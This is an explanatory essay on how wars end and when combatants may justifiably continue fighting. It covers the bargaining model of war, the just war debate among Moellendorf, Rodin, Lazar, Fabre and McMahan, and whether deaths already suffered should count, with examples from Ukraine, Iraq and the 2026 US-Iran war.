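# Ending a War Once Begun: How Combatants, Human and AI, Decide Whether to Fight On and How to Stop

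## The decision to stop a war and what it depends on

War termination is the process by which fighting ends, whether through victory, surrender, settlement or exhaustion. Moral philosophers study when a combatant ought to stop, while political scientists study why combatants so often fight on when both would gain by stopping. For as long as a war lasts, each government or rebel leadership fighting it, or an AI system acting for one of them, has to decide whether to stop and how.

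The answers can change from month to month, as allies drop out, a war aim slips out of reach, or a massacre begins that only further fighting could stop. A combatant that wants to stop may also find no way to do so. The war between the United States and Iran, which began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, is a current example. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed an initial deal in June. The deal required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell its oil, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By 1 December they still had no settlement. They disagreed above all over the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to AFP's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026). In Khaleej Times' *Washington,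 Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), Dennis Ross, a former US negotiator, says that each side defines an acceptable end in terms the other cannot accept. Both governments signed the June deal to end the war, so their difficulty since then has been at least as much how to end it as whether to end it.

### The ways wars end

A combatant can stop fighting by agreement with the enemy, unilaterally, or because the enemy has left it no choice. Most wars end in one of five ways, which differ in who makes the decision.

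In a conquest, the winner alone decides to end the war, by destroying the other side's forces or overthrowing its government. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) explains how the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that tracks armed conflicts worldwide, records such endings. One of its examples is Romania, where rebels ousted Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime on 23 December 1989, though forces loyal to him fought on for two more days.

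In a surrender, the losing side's leaders decide to stop when they could still fight on for a while, usually on terms that the winner dictates. Kreutz classifies both conquest and surrender as victory, which makes sense for counting wars but hides a difference that matters to the losing side. Unlike a conquered side, a side that can still surrender has something to offer the winner, who would otherwise have to fight more battles.

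A settlement requires every main party to agree. Kreutz counts a text as a peace agreement only if it resolves or regulates the dispute, or a central part of it, and all or the main parties sign or accept it.

A ceasefire also needs both sides, but they agree only to stop fighting, which leaves the dispute unresolved. If the ceasefire lasts and no treaty follows, the front line becomes something like a border, and the war becomes what diplomats call a frozen conflict. A ceasefire binds only those who accept it, so the parties can disagree even about whom it covers. When Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced the US-Iranian ceasefire on 8 April 2026, he said it extended to Lebanon. Hours later Israel said it did not, and attacked, as the newsletter review *how do wars end* (2026) recounts.

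One side can withdraw its forces without anyone else's agreement. Whether the war then ends depends on the enemy, who may pursue them, and on any other parties to the fighting, who may carry on without the side that left.

Some wars stop without anyone clearly deciding to stop them. Kreutz treats a conflict as over once a calendar year passes with fewer than 25 battle-related deaths, and he codes the ending as "low activity" if he finds neither a victory nor an agreement. Eritrea and Ethiopia left the data this way after fighting a major battle in 2016, because the Uppsala researchers recorded no deaths between them in 2017. A good deal of violence can remain after such an ending. The Algerian rebel group GIA counts as finished in 2003, although it made occasional attacks over the next two years.

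Most wars between states end without outright victory. The Uppsala data in *how do wars end* cover 52 such wars from 1946 to 2023, with 72 endings because some wars stopped and started again. Of these, 39 were military, meaning either a victory or a petering out, and 33 were diplomatic. In *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias put victories at 30% of interstate wars. *How wars end* (2022), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, found ceasefires about twice as common as peace agreements, at 30% and 16%.

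Panke's *How Wars End*, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states, finds that victory by one side was the most common ending from 1945 until the end of the 1970s. Since then, most wars have subsided with no victor and no agreement. A combatant thinking about how to stop should therefore expect the enemy to still be there afterwards, and probably still armed. Fighting resumed within ten years after 18 of the 72 endings in the interstate data.

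### The rules for starting a war, and the missing rules for ending one

Just war theory is the branch of ethics that tries to work out which wars are permissible and what combatants may do in them. Its conditions for starting a war go by the Latin name jus ad bellum. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, gives the usual six:

- Just cause: the war is an attempt to prevent or correct a wrong serious enough to justify war.
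- Necessity, or last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause exists.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does to people who have not forfeited their protection is not excessive for the good it achieves.
- Reasonable chance of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aims.
- Legitimate authority: those who wage the war have the standing to do so.
- Right intention: they are pursuing the just cause and not using it as an excuse for something else.

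Of these conditions, Lazar thinks only necessity and proportionality are strictly required, because a war that fails the other four might still be the least awful option open to a state. We judge proportionality by comparing the war with what would happen if nobody resisted the threat, and necessity by comparing it with every other way of averting or reducing the threat. If someone is trying to kill me, killing him is proportionate, but if I could stop him by knocking him out, killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Both judgments rest on forecasts, so a war can pass these tests on the day it begins and fail them a year later.

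For a long time just war theorists worked mainly with jus ad bellum and with jus in bello, the rules for conduct during a war. In the 2000s Gary Bass, Brian Orend and others developed a third part, jus post bellum, on what the parties owe each other after the war. None of these parts covered when a combatant should stop fighting. A few scattered precursors had touched on the question, such as Tony Coady's 1989 writing on "extrication morality", the ethics of getting out of a wrong one is already committing. In 2008 Darrel Moellendorf and David Rodin independently published proposals for filling the gap. Moellendorf called the missing part jus ex bello, and Rodin called it jus terminatio.

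Rodin (2011), in *Ending War*, later described how the four parts of just war theory fit together. Jus ad bellum governs the passage from peace into war, and jus in bello governs conduct while the war lasts. Jus terminatio governs the passage back to peace, and jus post bellum governs conduct afterwards. The two central questions of jus terminatio, the new part, are when a combatant is obliged to end a war and how it can do so in the morally best way.

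Moellendorf, in *Jus ex Bello* (2008), proposed answers to both questions. A combatant may continue a war only if the war still has a just cause, is still proportionate and is still likely to succeed, and only if no diplomatic remedy is available. The diplomatic condition replaces the requirement of last resort, because a state that went to war without trying the alternatives cannot go back and try them first. Moellendorf instead asks the state to look for diplomatic openings now and work to create them. When a war fails any of these tests, the combatant should leave in a way that limits casualties and spares vital infrastructure and the institutions that maintain law and order. If the cause is still just but the war cannot achieve it, the departing side must also do what it can to lessen the injustice it leaves behind. Moellendorf was writing during the American debate over leaving Iraq,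 and had in mind questions such as whether a withdrawing army could shield the relatively stable Kurdish region from a civil war elsewhere in the country.

Lazar holds that ending a war needs no doctrine of its own. He places jus ex bello within jus ad bellum, since the permissibility of a war as a whole must be judged when deciding to continue it as well as when launching it. Rodin rejects a similar view, that a combatant could apply the ad bellum conditions continuously and stop as soon as one of them fails. He argues that an invader who has brought down a government may have had no right to invade, yet may still be obliged to stay for a time to prevent a collapse into anarchy. Part of this disagreement is about labels, since all three writers think that a combatant has to judge the war afresh as it goes on. But Rodin's example is a difficulty for anyone who would only reapply the ad bellum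 conditions, because the occupier's duty to stay arises from the wrong of having invaded.

### Why a deal better than fighting usually exists

When ending a war requires the other side's agreement, one side's decision to stop is not enough. The standard account of how combatants reach agreement, or fail to, is the bargaining model of war, which political scientists take mainly from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon started from the puzzle that war is costly to both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever result it produces. He was writing about how wars begin, but by the time of *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003), scholars were using the model to treat a war's start, conduct, end and consequences as a single bargaining process. Fearon's reasoning also applies to a war already under way if one counts only the costs still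 to come.

Suppose two sides are fighting over a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight to the finish, side A will win with probability 0.7, the winner will take the whole province, and finishing the war will cost each side 10. Fighting on is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. A gains from any deal that gives it more than 60, and B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 20, so that A gets less than 80. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than fighting on, and this interval is called the bargaining range.

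The range is 20 wide because the two sides would waste a total of 20 by fighting. In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. The range then runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, and it is not empty as long as fighting costs anything. Because these costs are relative to the stakes, a side that cares little about the province has a high cost even if it expects to lose few soldiers.

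News from the front changes the range. If A loses a large battle and its chance of winning drops to 0.5, the range falls to between 40 and 60, and B will now refuse a 70–30 split that it would have accepted before the battle. If instead the cost of finishing the war doubles to 20 for each side, the range widens to between 50 and 90. The calculation doesn't include losses already suffered or the justice of either side's cause. Even if A is the aggressor, every deal in the original range gives it more than half of the province.

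Fearon's result needs three assumptions, and he thought none of them very strong. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Their leaders must not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a guaranteed half, though Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate each other for not dividing it.

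The assumption about divisibility draws the most obvious objection, since some things do not seem divisible. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian war, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon answers that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. They could even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. Where states cannot do such things, he thinks the cause more often lies in domestic politics than in the disputed thing itself. Nobody proposed that the princes take turns on the throne, because no public would have accepted it. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the later theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) agree that compromises exist in many cases, but they report work by others on disputes where they may not, such as those over sacred sites or those in which pride or ideology rules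 out any middle ground. They also credit Robert Powell with the point that the loser may refuse to honour the result of drawing lots.

The simple model also treats each side as a single decision maker and the rest of the war as a single lottery draw that settles everything. Real combatants can stop halfway, and real governments contain some people who gain from the war and others who lose from it. These simplifications affect where the range lies and who can accept a deal within it, but they don't change the basic point that fighting wastes something the two sides could have shared.

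Fearon gives two main reasons why opponents fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. First, each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and because each can get better terms by exaggerating, neither can safely take the other's word. Second, the sides may face a commitment problem, in which they can find such a deal but both know that at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. Battles tend to correct mistaken beliefs about strength, but they do not make an enemy's promises easier to trust.

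## Checking whether the original reasons for the war still hold

Even when a deal exists that both sides would prefer to fighting, they may take months to find it. In the meantime, each has to decide whether it is justified in continuing to fight. Each can apply Moellendorf's four tests for continuing a war: just cause, the lack of a diplomatic remedy, chance of success and proportionality.

### Running the four tests again

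Just cause comes first, because the other tests measure the war against it. A combatant can lose its just cause by achieving it, but in a defensive war it is hard to say when that has happened. A country might count itself safe once it has driven the invader back over the border, or only once it has disarmed the invader or overthrown the invader's government. *Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban 2014) treats this as a choice about risk. Each further step makes another attack less likely by moving danger onto other people, many of them civilians. Blum and Luban conclude that a country must stop fighting once its risk has fallen to a level it can fairly be asked to bear, even if some risk and some grievances remain and it gets only a wary coexistence. As a rough check on that level, they suggest a comparison with dangers such as crime and disease. People who demand far stricter protection from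 foreign enemies than from these have probably misjudged the risk, though Blum and Luban allow that some difference can be reasonable.

A new cause can also replace the old one. Moellendorf accepts three kinds of just cause for continuing a war: a wrong from before the war that persists, a wrong that arose during the war, and a wrong that would probably follow if the combatant simply left. The third kind depends on a forecast, so Moellendorf thinks we should be less confident about it. In 2007, for example, people who wanted American troops to stay in Iraq predicted that the state would collapse if they left. But in a poll that summer, 65 to 70% of Iraqis said the recent American troop increase had made security worse, and 47% wanted the troops out immediately, so the troops may themselves have been part of the danger.

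When the cause changes, the combatant has to run the other three tests again. An army that was well placed to topple a government may have no hope of holding the country together afterwards.

A war becomes unnecessary if a diplomatic route to the same end opens up, and can become necessary if that route closes. Combatants have to look for diplomatic routes as well as wait for them. Moellendorf criticised President George W. Bush for failing to do so. The Iraq Study Group, an advisory panel, had recommended bringing other powers in the region into a peace effort, and Bush rejected the advice without trying it.

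A combatant that is losing should ask whether the war itself is failing or only the strategy. If another strategy would work and respect the rules of conduct, the combatant can switch to it. If no such strategy exists, the war itself fails the test.

A war can also succeed in part. Suppose an invader tries to annex a whole country, and the defenders realize they can recover everything except a border strip, a tenth of their territory. In *War Exit*, the philosopher Cécile Fabre (2014) argues that they may fight on if an invasion aimed only at the other nine tenths would have given them a just cause for war. If they could win back too little to have justified starting a war, they ought to stop. She applies the same standard to rebels who know they cannot win and fight only to improve their bargaining position in later talks. They may do so only for concessions that would justify a war in their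 own right, and they should stop once the government offers those concessions.

The judgment of whether a war is proportionate can change partway through, even when the war is going well. In an example of Rodin's, a state expects to lose 1,000 lives recovering stolen territory and rightly judges this proportionate. After 200 deaths it holds 80% of the territory, and recovering the rest will take another 800 lives. The total would match the original estimate, yet 800 deaths may be too many for the last fifth. Rodin saw a contradiction between judging the war at the start and judging it continuously. Lazar replies in a 2010 working paper, *Endings and Aftermath in the Ethics of War*, that the first judgment was between only two options, recovering everything with 1,000 deaths and recovering nothing with none. Stopping at 80% after 200 deaths is a third option, which became apparent only during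 the fighting. Proportionality is always a comparison, and Lazar's reply implies that a combatant should compare fighting on with the best place to stop now. Whether that comparison should include the 200 deaths already suffered is a separate dispute.

### The independence thesis

The claim that a verdict on starting a war does not settle whether to continue it is known as the independence thesis. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, argues for it in four steps:

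1. Whether going to war is justified depends on a set of conditions. A war must meet every one of them, and meeting them all is enough.
2. Each of these conditions also applies to continuing a war.
3. After a war begins, the relevant facts may change, or reasonable beliefs about them may change, so that the war now fails a condition it used to meet or meets one it used to fail.
4. Therefore the morality of continuing a war is distinct from the morality of starting it.

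Moellendorf supports the argument with two invented cases. In one, terrorists kill several thousand civilians in a powerful democracy and are about to strike again. They operate from a country whose fundamentalist government ignores demands to close their camps and hand over their leaders. The democracy and its allies invade, and Moellendorf stipulates that the war meets every condition. Ten years later the camps are gone, and a new government has made some progress on the rights of women and religious minorities. But remnants of the old regime control large areas, thousands of people have died, and the allies have no credible strategy for victory. The war began justly, but its proportionality and chance of success now look doubtful.

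The case resembles the war in Afghanistan. Moellendorf suggests in *"Jus Ex Bello" and the Continued Justice of Ukraine's Fight Against Russia* (2023) that the American withdrawal of 2021 arguably showed how hard it is to accept that a war must end while a just cause for fighting remains.

The other case starts the same way, except that the democracy invades before seriously trying diplomacy, so the war is unnecessary and therefore unjust. Once the fighting starts, diplomacy is no longer possible. A victory for the fundamentalists would now give terrorists a secure base and strengthen the regime against its opponents at home. Moellendorf concludes that the democracy may continue the war, even though it should not have started it.

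The argument is sound if step 4 means that the two verdicts can differ. It does not show that different principles govern the two decisions, and step 2 suggests that the principles are mostly the same.

### Objections from Walzer, Lazar and Steinhoff

Michael Walzer holds that resistance to aggression is "always justified". If so, a defensive war remains justified as long as the aggression lasts, whatever happens to the other conditions. Moellendorf objects that a country could then justifiably fight on when a satisfactory diplomatic solution was available, or when it had no hope of winning and the civilian deaths far exceeded any benefit. Walzer's position is strongest where the only problem is poor odds. Lazar, for instance, thinks that a people may fight a war of national defence even when its prospects are slight. But it is much harder to see what could justify killing people for something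 a country could get by signing an agreement.

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff agrees with Lazar that ending a war needs no doctrine of its own. Lazar points out that going to war isn't like jumping off a building, after which it is pointless to ask whether one is justified in falling. People keep a war going by their choices, and each order and each shot needs a justification. Combatants therefore have to ask constantly whether fighting is justified, and the question is the same whether they are taking up arms or refusing to lay them down.

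Steinhoff (2017), in *Just Cause and the Continuous Application of Jus ad Bellum*, compares war with personal self-defence. If Paul tries to slit my throat, I may beat him for as long as it takes to stop him. Once he is unconscious I must stop, and no legal system needs separate criteria to establish that.

Moellendorf replies to Lazar that starting a war and continuing it happen in different circumstances, so the questions of whether to start and whether to continue can have different true answers. This is correct, but neither Lazar nor Steinhoff denies it, so the dispute makes little practical difference.

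International law has a similar dispute, with more at stake. Training slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2024), state that force used in self-defence must remain necessary and proportionate, and becomes unlawful when it is not. *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that lawyers should assess those strikes mainly under the rules on how wars are fought, because Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least April 2024. If that is right, a state already at war can avoid much of the test it would have to pass to start one. The moral case for the test does not support this exemption, because a war keeps killing people after it starts.

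### Rodin's objections

Rodin thinks that continuing a war raises problems that starting one does not. A country at war can be defeated and lose prestige, military strength and perhaps its safety. If avoiding these losses counts as a new aim, a government seems to gain permission to do more harm simply by having started the war. Steinhoff replies that the government should have counted the risk of defeat beforehand, just as a surgeon considers the risk of botching an operation before starting it.

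Rodin's own proposal in *Ending War* is close to this. He argues that a government should start a war only if the cause outweighs the combined expected harms of fighting and possible defeat, and that only a side whose war is just may cite the harms of defeat as a reason to go on. He compares an unjust combatant to a squatter expecting an important letter at the house he has occupied. The squatter will miss the letter if he leaves, but that gives him no right to stay. Fabre is stricter and says even a just combatant may not kill for the sake of its prestige or bargaining position. It may fight on only if the harms of stopping would threaten its people's prospects of a minimally decent life, and even then it must also justify killing these particular enemy soldiers.

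Rodin also holds that a war wrongly begun remains wrong, even when stopping would be worse. In *The War Trap* (2015) he imagines someone who dangles another person out of a window for fun, then realises that this is wrong but is not strong enough to pull the victim back in. The dangler must not let go, but Rodin thinks each further minute still wrongs the victim. If dangling someone for ten minutes were a graver offence than dangling them for less, a dangler who repented after five minutes but held on for five more would be guilty of the graver offence. Rodin argues that a state may likewise be obliged to continue an unjust war and still do wrong by continuing it.

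Moellendorf replies that the action changes when its purpose changes. Suppose a rescuer seizes the victim from the dangler but is also too weak to pull them in, and so holds on and shouts for help. The rescuer does nothing wrong, and the repentant dangler is now doing the same thing for the same reason. Moellendorf also objects that if holding on and letting go are both wrong, it is unclear why the dangler must hold on. This objection is weaker, because Rodin can say that letting go is much worse than holding on.

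Steinhoff sides with Moellendorf because an offence in criminal law requires a guilty mind, which the repentant dangler no longer has. The dangler would still owe the victim compensation for the whole time, including the minutes after repenting. I think this keeps what is right in Rodin's view, that a wrongdoer cannot cancel a debt by repenting, without treating the rescue itself as wrong.

The analogy makes a repentant aggressor's case for staying look stronger than it is. Holding on burdens only the person it saves, while an army that stays to prevent a massacre will usually kill people who would otherwise have lived. It is also harder to tell whether a government has really changed its purpose than whether one person has.

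### When the permission to fight lapses or arises

Fabre argues that a combatant with a just cause may have to stop short of its aims even if it could still win. If the weapons it can aim at military targets run out or stop working, so that it could win only by deliberately attacking civilians, it has a duty to stop unless something outweighs that duty. It has the same duty if more fighting would ruin the chance of a lasting peace that protects its people's basic rights, even if that peace gives it less than it is justly owed. Depending on why the war must end, a government can owe this duty to enemy soldiers whom it has no right to kill, to enemy civilians, or to its own soldiers and citizens, who would die for nothing.

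An aggressor can also acquire a justification for fighting. If its victim repels the invasion and then invades with no right to do so, the original aggressor may defend itself. Fabre's historical example is East Prussia in April 1945, where some German commanders knew the war was lost but fought on so that civilians could flee west and soldiers could surrender to the British and Americans. Soviet troops had been carrying out mass rapes and executing prisoners, and Fabre thinks the commanders had at least a provisional justification for holding the line.

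Whether the invasion created the aggressor's new cause also matters. Suppose a natural disaster strikes the invaded country and its government uses the chaos to massacre a minority. If the massacre would have justified intervention in peacetime, the aggressor has a strong case for staying to stop it. If the invasion caused the chaos instead, Fabre's answer depends on whom further fighting would protect. The aggressor should leave if those people share responsibility for the unjust war, or presumably consented to it, because people who had no part in it would die to protect them. It may stay if those it would protect are innocent of starting the war.

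Fabre's test is stricter than Moellendorf's on the democracy that skipped diplomacy. She holds that a state whose own haste has destroyed the enemy's trust ought to end the war if the state, or those at whose request it fights, would be the ones to benefit from continuing it. The democracy therefore could not continue just to make itself safer, but it might continue for the sake of people in the invaded country who had no say in the invasion. I find this more convincing than Moellendorf's verdict, which lets the democracy benefit from its own decision to close off diplomacy.

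Any such permission may encourage aggression, since a government could start an unjust war hoping to acquire a justification later. Fabre answers that other states can still punish its leaders for starting the war. She also denies that we must always avoid giving others an incentive to do wrong, especially when avoiding it would mean abandoning victims whom we have put in danger. She is less sure about cases where an aggressor pursuing a new, just cause would also achieve its original unjust one, for instance by bringing down a government it had no right to attack. She thinks the answer depends on which outcome would be the lesser evil in each case.

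### What should prompt a review

Each condition can be judged by the facts or by what a combatant can reasonably believe. Suppose intelligence officers, through no fault of their own, report that the enemy's army is half its true size. The war never had a good chance of success on the facts, but it did on the available evidence until the true figure came out. This difference matters a great deal for whether to blame the leaders for starting the war. It matters much less for whether they should continue, because both readings give the same answer once the leaders know the true figure. Fabre says that leaders who made an unavoidable mistake are not to blame for having started the war, but that this does not justify them in continuing it.

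A war can also go badly even when the forecast behind it was correct. Moellendorf points out that an army can lose a battle it was likely to win, and that a sufficiently important defeat, or enough such defeats, changes the odds for the whole war. A government can therefore change its mind about continuing without admitting that it was wrong to begin.

A government should review its original case for war when an event removes something that case relied on. Moellendorf mentions popular support that fails to appear, and Fabre mentions the enemy getting a new weapon. Other such events are a serious offer of talks, a massacre, and achievement of the war's original aim. The government should also review the case at fixed intervals, because change can be gradual and a belief is reasonable only if the person holding it has looked at the evidence.

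Rodin suggests that a government whose first estimate of a war's cost has proved wrong should need considerably stronger evidence before it relies on a revised one. The same caution makes sense when a government finds a new reason to fight just as its original aim becomes unattainable.

### A checklist, applied to Ukraine in January 2023

In December 2022 Reinhard Merkel, a German legal philosopher, argued that Ukraine had a duty to enter negotiations to end its war with Russia. Moellendorf's reply, published the following month, goes through the four conditions, and one can turn it into a list of questions:

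1. Does the wrong that justified the war still exist, or has another taken its place? Russia was still trying to impose its rule on Ukraine and was committing war crimes. Merkel and Moellendorf agreed that Ukraine had a just cause.
2. Could anything short of fighting put the wrong right? Moellendorf thought not, though he says little in support of this, and it is the answer that a serious Russian offer would have changed most quickly.
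3. Is there still a reasonable chance of achieving the aim, or enough of it to justify a war? Moellendorf found the odds hard to judge, but noted that people had underestimated Ukraine from the start. That is a reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts, though it does not show that Ukraine would win.
4. Is the harm that the combatant does proportionate to what it can still achieve? Merkel counted the destruction of the war as a whole. Moellendorf counted only the harm that Ukraine imposed, including accidental deaths such as those in the Polish village of Przewodów, if a stray Ukrainian missile caused them. Otherwise an invader could oblige its victim to negotiate simply by committing enough atrocities.
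5. Do the people on whose behalf the combatant is fighting still want it to go on? In a Gallup poll of September 2022, 70% of Ukrainians favoured fighting until victory. Moellendorf accepts that the case would have been different if they had been demanding talks.
6. What would change these answers, and when will the government look at them again? For Ukraine in January 2023, a credible offer from Moscow, a collapse at the front or a sharp fall in public support would each have been reason to go back to the first question.

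## Deciding whether deaths already suffered should count

The deaths a war has already caused are evidence about how the rest of it will go. It is less clear whether they should count in any other way when a government decides whether to fight on. In 2003 former president Jimmy Carter, arguing against the invasion of Iraq, wrote that a war's violence must be proportional to the injury already suffered. Critics of Israel's 2008 invasion of Gaza reasoned similarly, comparing the many hundreds of Palestinian civilians Israel had killed with the few Israelis Hamas had killed in the years before. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls this a mistake in *Proportionality and Time* (2015). He argues that proportionality in a defensive war compares the harm the war causes with the harm it prevents, so past injuries do not count. The critics' figures were still relevant as evidence about future harm, because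 Hamas had tried hard to kill Israelis and had mostly failed. Defenders of the invasion replied that Hamas would soon have better missiles.

Deaths earlier in a war can help combatants predict what continuing it would bring. Philosophers disagree about whether those deaths should also count in their own right when deciding whether to fight on.

### The Test Case

McMahan's central example, the Test Case, concerns a state with a just cause that can justify at most 1,000 innocent deaths as a side effect of the fighting. "Innocent" here means that the victims have done nothing to forfeit their protection from harm. All the evidence suggests that the state can win within this limit, so it goes to war. The war goes badly, and 1,000 innocent people die without the state achieving any part of its aim. Its leaders now understand why their forecast was wrong, and reliable new evidence shows that they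 can achieve the whole aim at a cost of 500 more innocent deaths. (McMahan gives the same figures for deaths among the state's own soldiers, which doesn't affect the argument.)

On the Quota View, harm already done counts toward a fixed limit set by the value of the just cause. The state has reached its limit of 1,000 deaths and must stop, even if just one more death would bring victory. On the Prospective View, only harm still to come counts. Since the 500 further deaths expected are fewer than 1,000, the state may continue, though the total will be 1,500.

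It matters that the state has achieved nothing so far. When a war has partly succeeded, the Prospective View counts only the value of what remains to be won, which can make it stricter than the Quota View. The state discussed earlier has recovered 80% of its stolen territory for 200 lives and would need to lose 800 more to recover the rest. The total would stay within its limit of 1,000, so under the Quota View it has no reason to stop. Under the Prospective View, it may go on only if the last fifth of the territory is worth 800 lives by itself.

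### The faulty switch and the second state

McMahan defends the Prospective View with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a branch track, where it will kill one. Assume that she is morally permitted to cause at most two deaths to save the five. She pulls the switch, but an unforeseeable malfunction kills two people standing nearby, and the trolley continues towards the five. She repairs the switch in time to try again.

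If she diverts the trolley now, her efforts will have killed three people, which is over the limit. But she still faces her original choice between one death and five. McMahan concludes that she may pull the switch, and would still be allowed to even if she had carelessly overlooked the defect the first time.

Moellendorf disagrees. He retells the case with a limit of three deaths and three accidental deaths already suffered. As he describes it, the bystander must choose between killing three people while letting five die and killing four people to save five. Killing four to save five is disproportionate by assumption, so on this description she must not pull the switch. Yet the description seems to support McMahan. The three earlier deaths count in both options, so the total is eight deaths if she does nothing and four if she acts. Pulling the switch is wrong only if the limit applies whatever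 the alternative is, which is what McMahan and Moellendorf disagree about.

One might also object that two pulls of a switch are separate rescues, while two phases of a war belong to a single undertaking that has to be proportionate as a whole. McMahan answers by changing who finishes the war. Suppose the first state withdraws, and another state, which has killed nobody, starts its own war for the same just cause and achieves it, causing 500 innocent deaths. The second state's war seems proportionate, because it is not responsible for the first state's 1,000 killings. It would be strange if the second state could permissibly do this while the first could not achieve the same aim in the same way, with the same number of deaths. McMahan also describes a case in between, in which the fighting stops and a new government of the first state later sends entirely different troops.

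McMahan accepts that a war with 1,500 innocent deaths is disproportionate as a whole. But the war was already disproportionate once it had killed 1,000 innocent people without achieving its aim, and stopping cannot undo that. The state can only choose whether the disproportionate war fails or succeeds.

Moellendorf gives a formula for this kind of reasoning, which he discusses first as a way of managing any costly project. Let B be the benefit of completing the project, C<sub>t</sub> the costs up to now and C<sub>c</sub> the costs of completing it, with costs written as negative numbers. It is rational to continue as long as

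B + C<sub>t</sub> + C<sub>c</sub> > C<sub>t</sub>

The left side is the overall result of finishing, and the right side is the overall result of stopping now. In the Test Case, if we measure the benefit by the number of innocent deaths it can justify, B is 1,000, C<sub>t</sub> is −1,000 and C<sub>c</sub> is −500. Finishing comes to −500 and stopping to −1,000, so finishing is better even though the result is still a net loss. Subtracting C<sub>t</sub> from both sides leaves B + C<sub>c</sub> > 0, so the deaths already suffered don't affect the comparison, however many there were.

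### Whether the killing would ever have to stop

Moellendorf accepts that this is often a sensible way to treat money. He objects to applying it to killing because it sets no limit on the total number of deaths. If the state kills another 500 people, fails again and receives another forecast of 500, the formula gives the same answer. The state could also restart the count from zero before reaching its limit, for example if it learned after 800 deaths that victory would take 900 more. Moellendorf argues that proportionality presupposes that a just cause has limited value, so a test that allows unlimited killing for that cause does not measure a war's proportionality.

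Fabre puts the worry in terms of the people at risk. Suppose that repelling an invasion can justify 15,000 deaths, that 10,000 people have died for negligible gains, and that victory would take 8,000 more lives. The limit originally ruled out the last 3,000 of these deaths. On the Prospective View, it no longer does, simply because the war has gone badly. One can reply that people's protection also depends on luck under the Quota View. The 8,000 are protected only because others died before them, and would not have been protected if they had been among the first to die.

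Moellendorf also fears that, on the Prospective View, critics of long wars such as the one in Afghanistan could no longer object to the total harm. This is only partly right, because a defender of the view can still condemn a war as a whole. In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) argues that Israel's war in Gaza from October 2023 to late October 2025 egregiously violated the requirements of proportionality and necessity. But on the Prospective View, a high total does not by itself show that a war must stop now.

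McMahan gives two replies to the objection about unlimited killing. First, he thinks reasonable forecasts are extremely unlikely to be wrong many times in a row. A government whose forecasts keep failing is almost certainly incompetent or biased, so we should trust each new forecast less than the one before. Before long, its promise of victory with an acceptable number of further deaths would no longer justify continuing the war.

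He admits that this shows only that the problem is rare, but he also argues that the Prospective View gives the right answer even in the rare case. Suppose a government should spend no more than $1 million of public money to save one life, and it has a method that costs a penny per attempt and works 99.99% of the time. Through extraordinary bad luck, the first 10 billion attempts fail, costing $100 million. The next attempt still has a 99.99% chance of saving the person. On the Quota View, the government must not spend another penny, because it passed its limit long ago. McMahan thinks it clearly may, provided it still has plenty of money.

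The penny case is a serious problem for the Quota View, but it supports the Prospective View less than McMahan suggests. Each attempt in it costs almost nothing, whereas each attempt in the Test Case kills hundreds of people. Someone could accept the cost of another penny, or another very small risk of death, and still think that a state may not keep imposing the same grave harm indefinitely for the same benefit.

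The Prospective View also seems to invite bad faith. Before the war, planners would know that the limit is 1,000 deaths, but that they could permissibly exceed it if things went wrong. McMahan compares a planner who prepares for this to a switch operator who has heard of the freak malfunction and learns how to repair it. Such preparation seems prudent as long as the malfunction is improbable. McMahan says that if planners think there is a substantial chance of exceeding the limit, the war is probably disproportionate to begin with.

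### Whether victory can redeem the dead

Leaders often treat past deaths as a reason to continue a war. In the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln asked the living to resolve that the dead "shall not have died in vain". *Military Stalemate and the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Biggs, 2026), a study of the First World War, describes the psychological pull of past losses. But past deaths may still deserve some weight, even if people can give them too much.

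McMahan gives the name Redemption Thesis to the claim that achieving the just cause can partly redeem earlier sacrifices, and that this is a further good that counts in favour of continuing. He compares a soldier's death to the years of hardship a woman endures to train for a vocation, when she dies just before she can begin it. Her later death makes those years largely pointless. Similarly, whether the war is won can affect the significance of a soldier's earlier death. Victory can give it a significance that it would lack in defeat, and his parents can take some comfort from that. McMahan does not claim that victory makes the soldier's own loss any smaller. It may make the loss greater, because if he had survived he would have lived in a free country instead of a conquered one.

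How much victory redeems a death depends on what the dead person had invested in the cause. Victory does less to redeem the death of a soldier whom his own side kills by accident, and nothing to redeem that of a mercenary who fought only for pay. Civilians who die as a side effect of the fighting have usually risked nothing for the cause, so victory does little or nothing to redeem their deaths. It also cannot redeem the deaths of soldiers who fought for an unjust cause.

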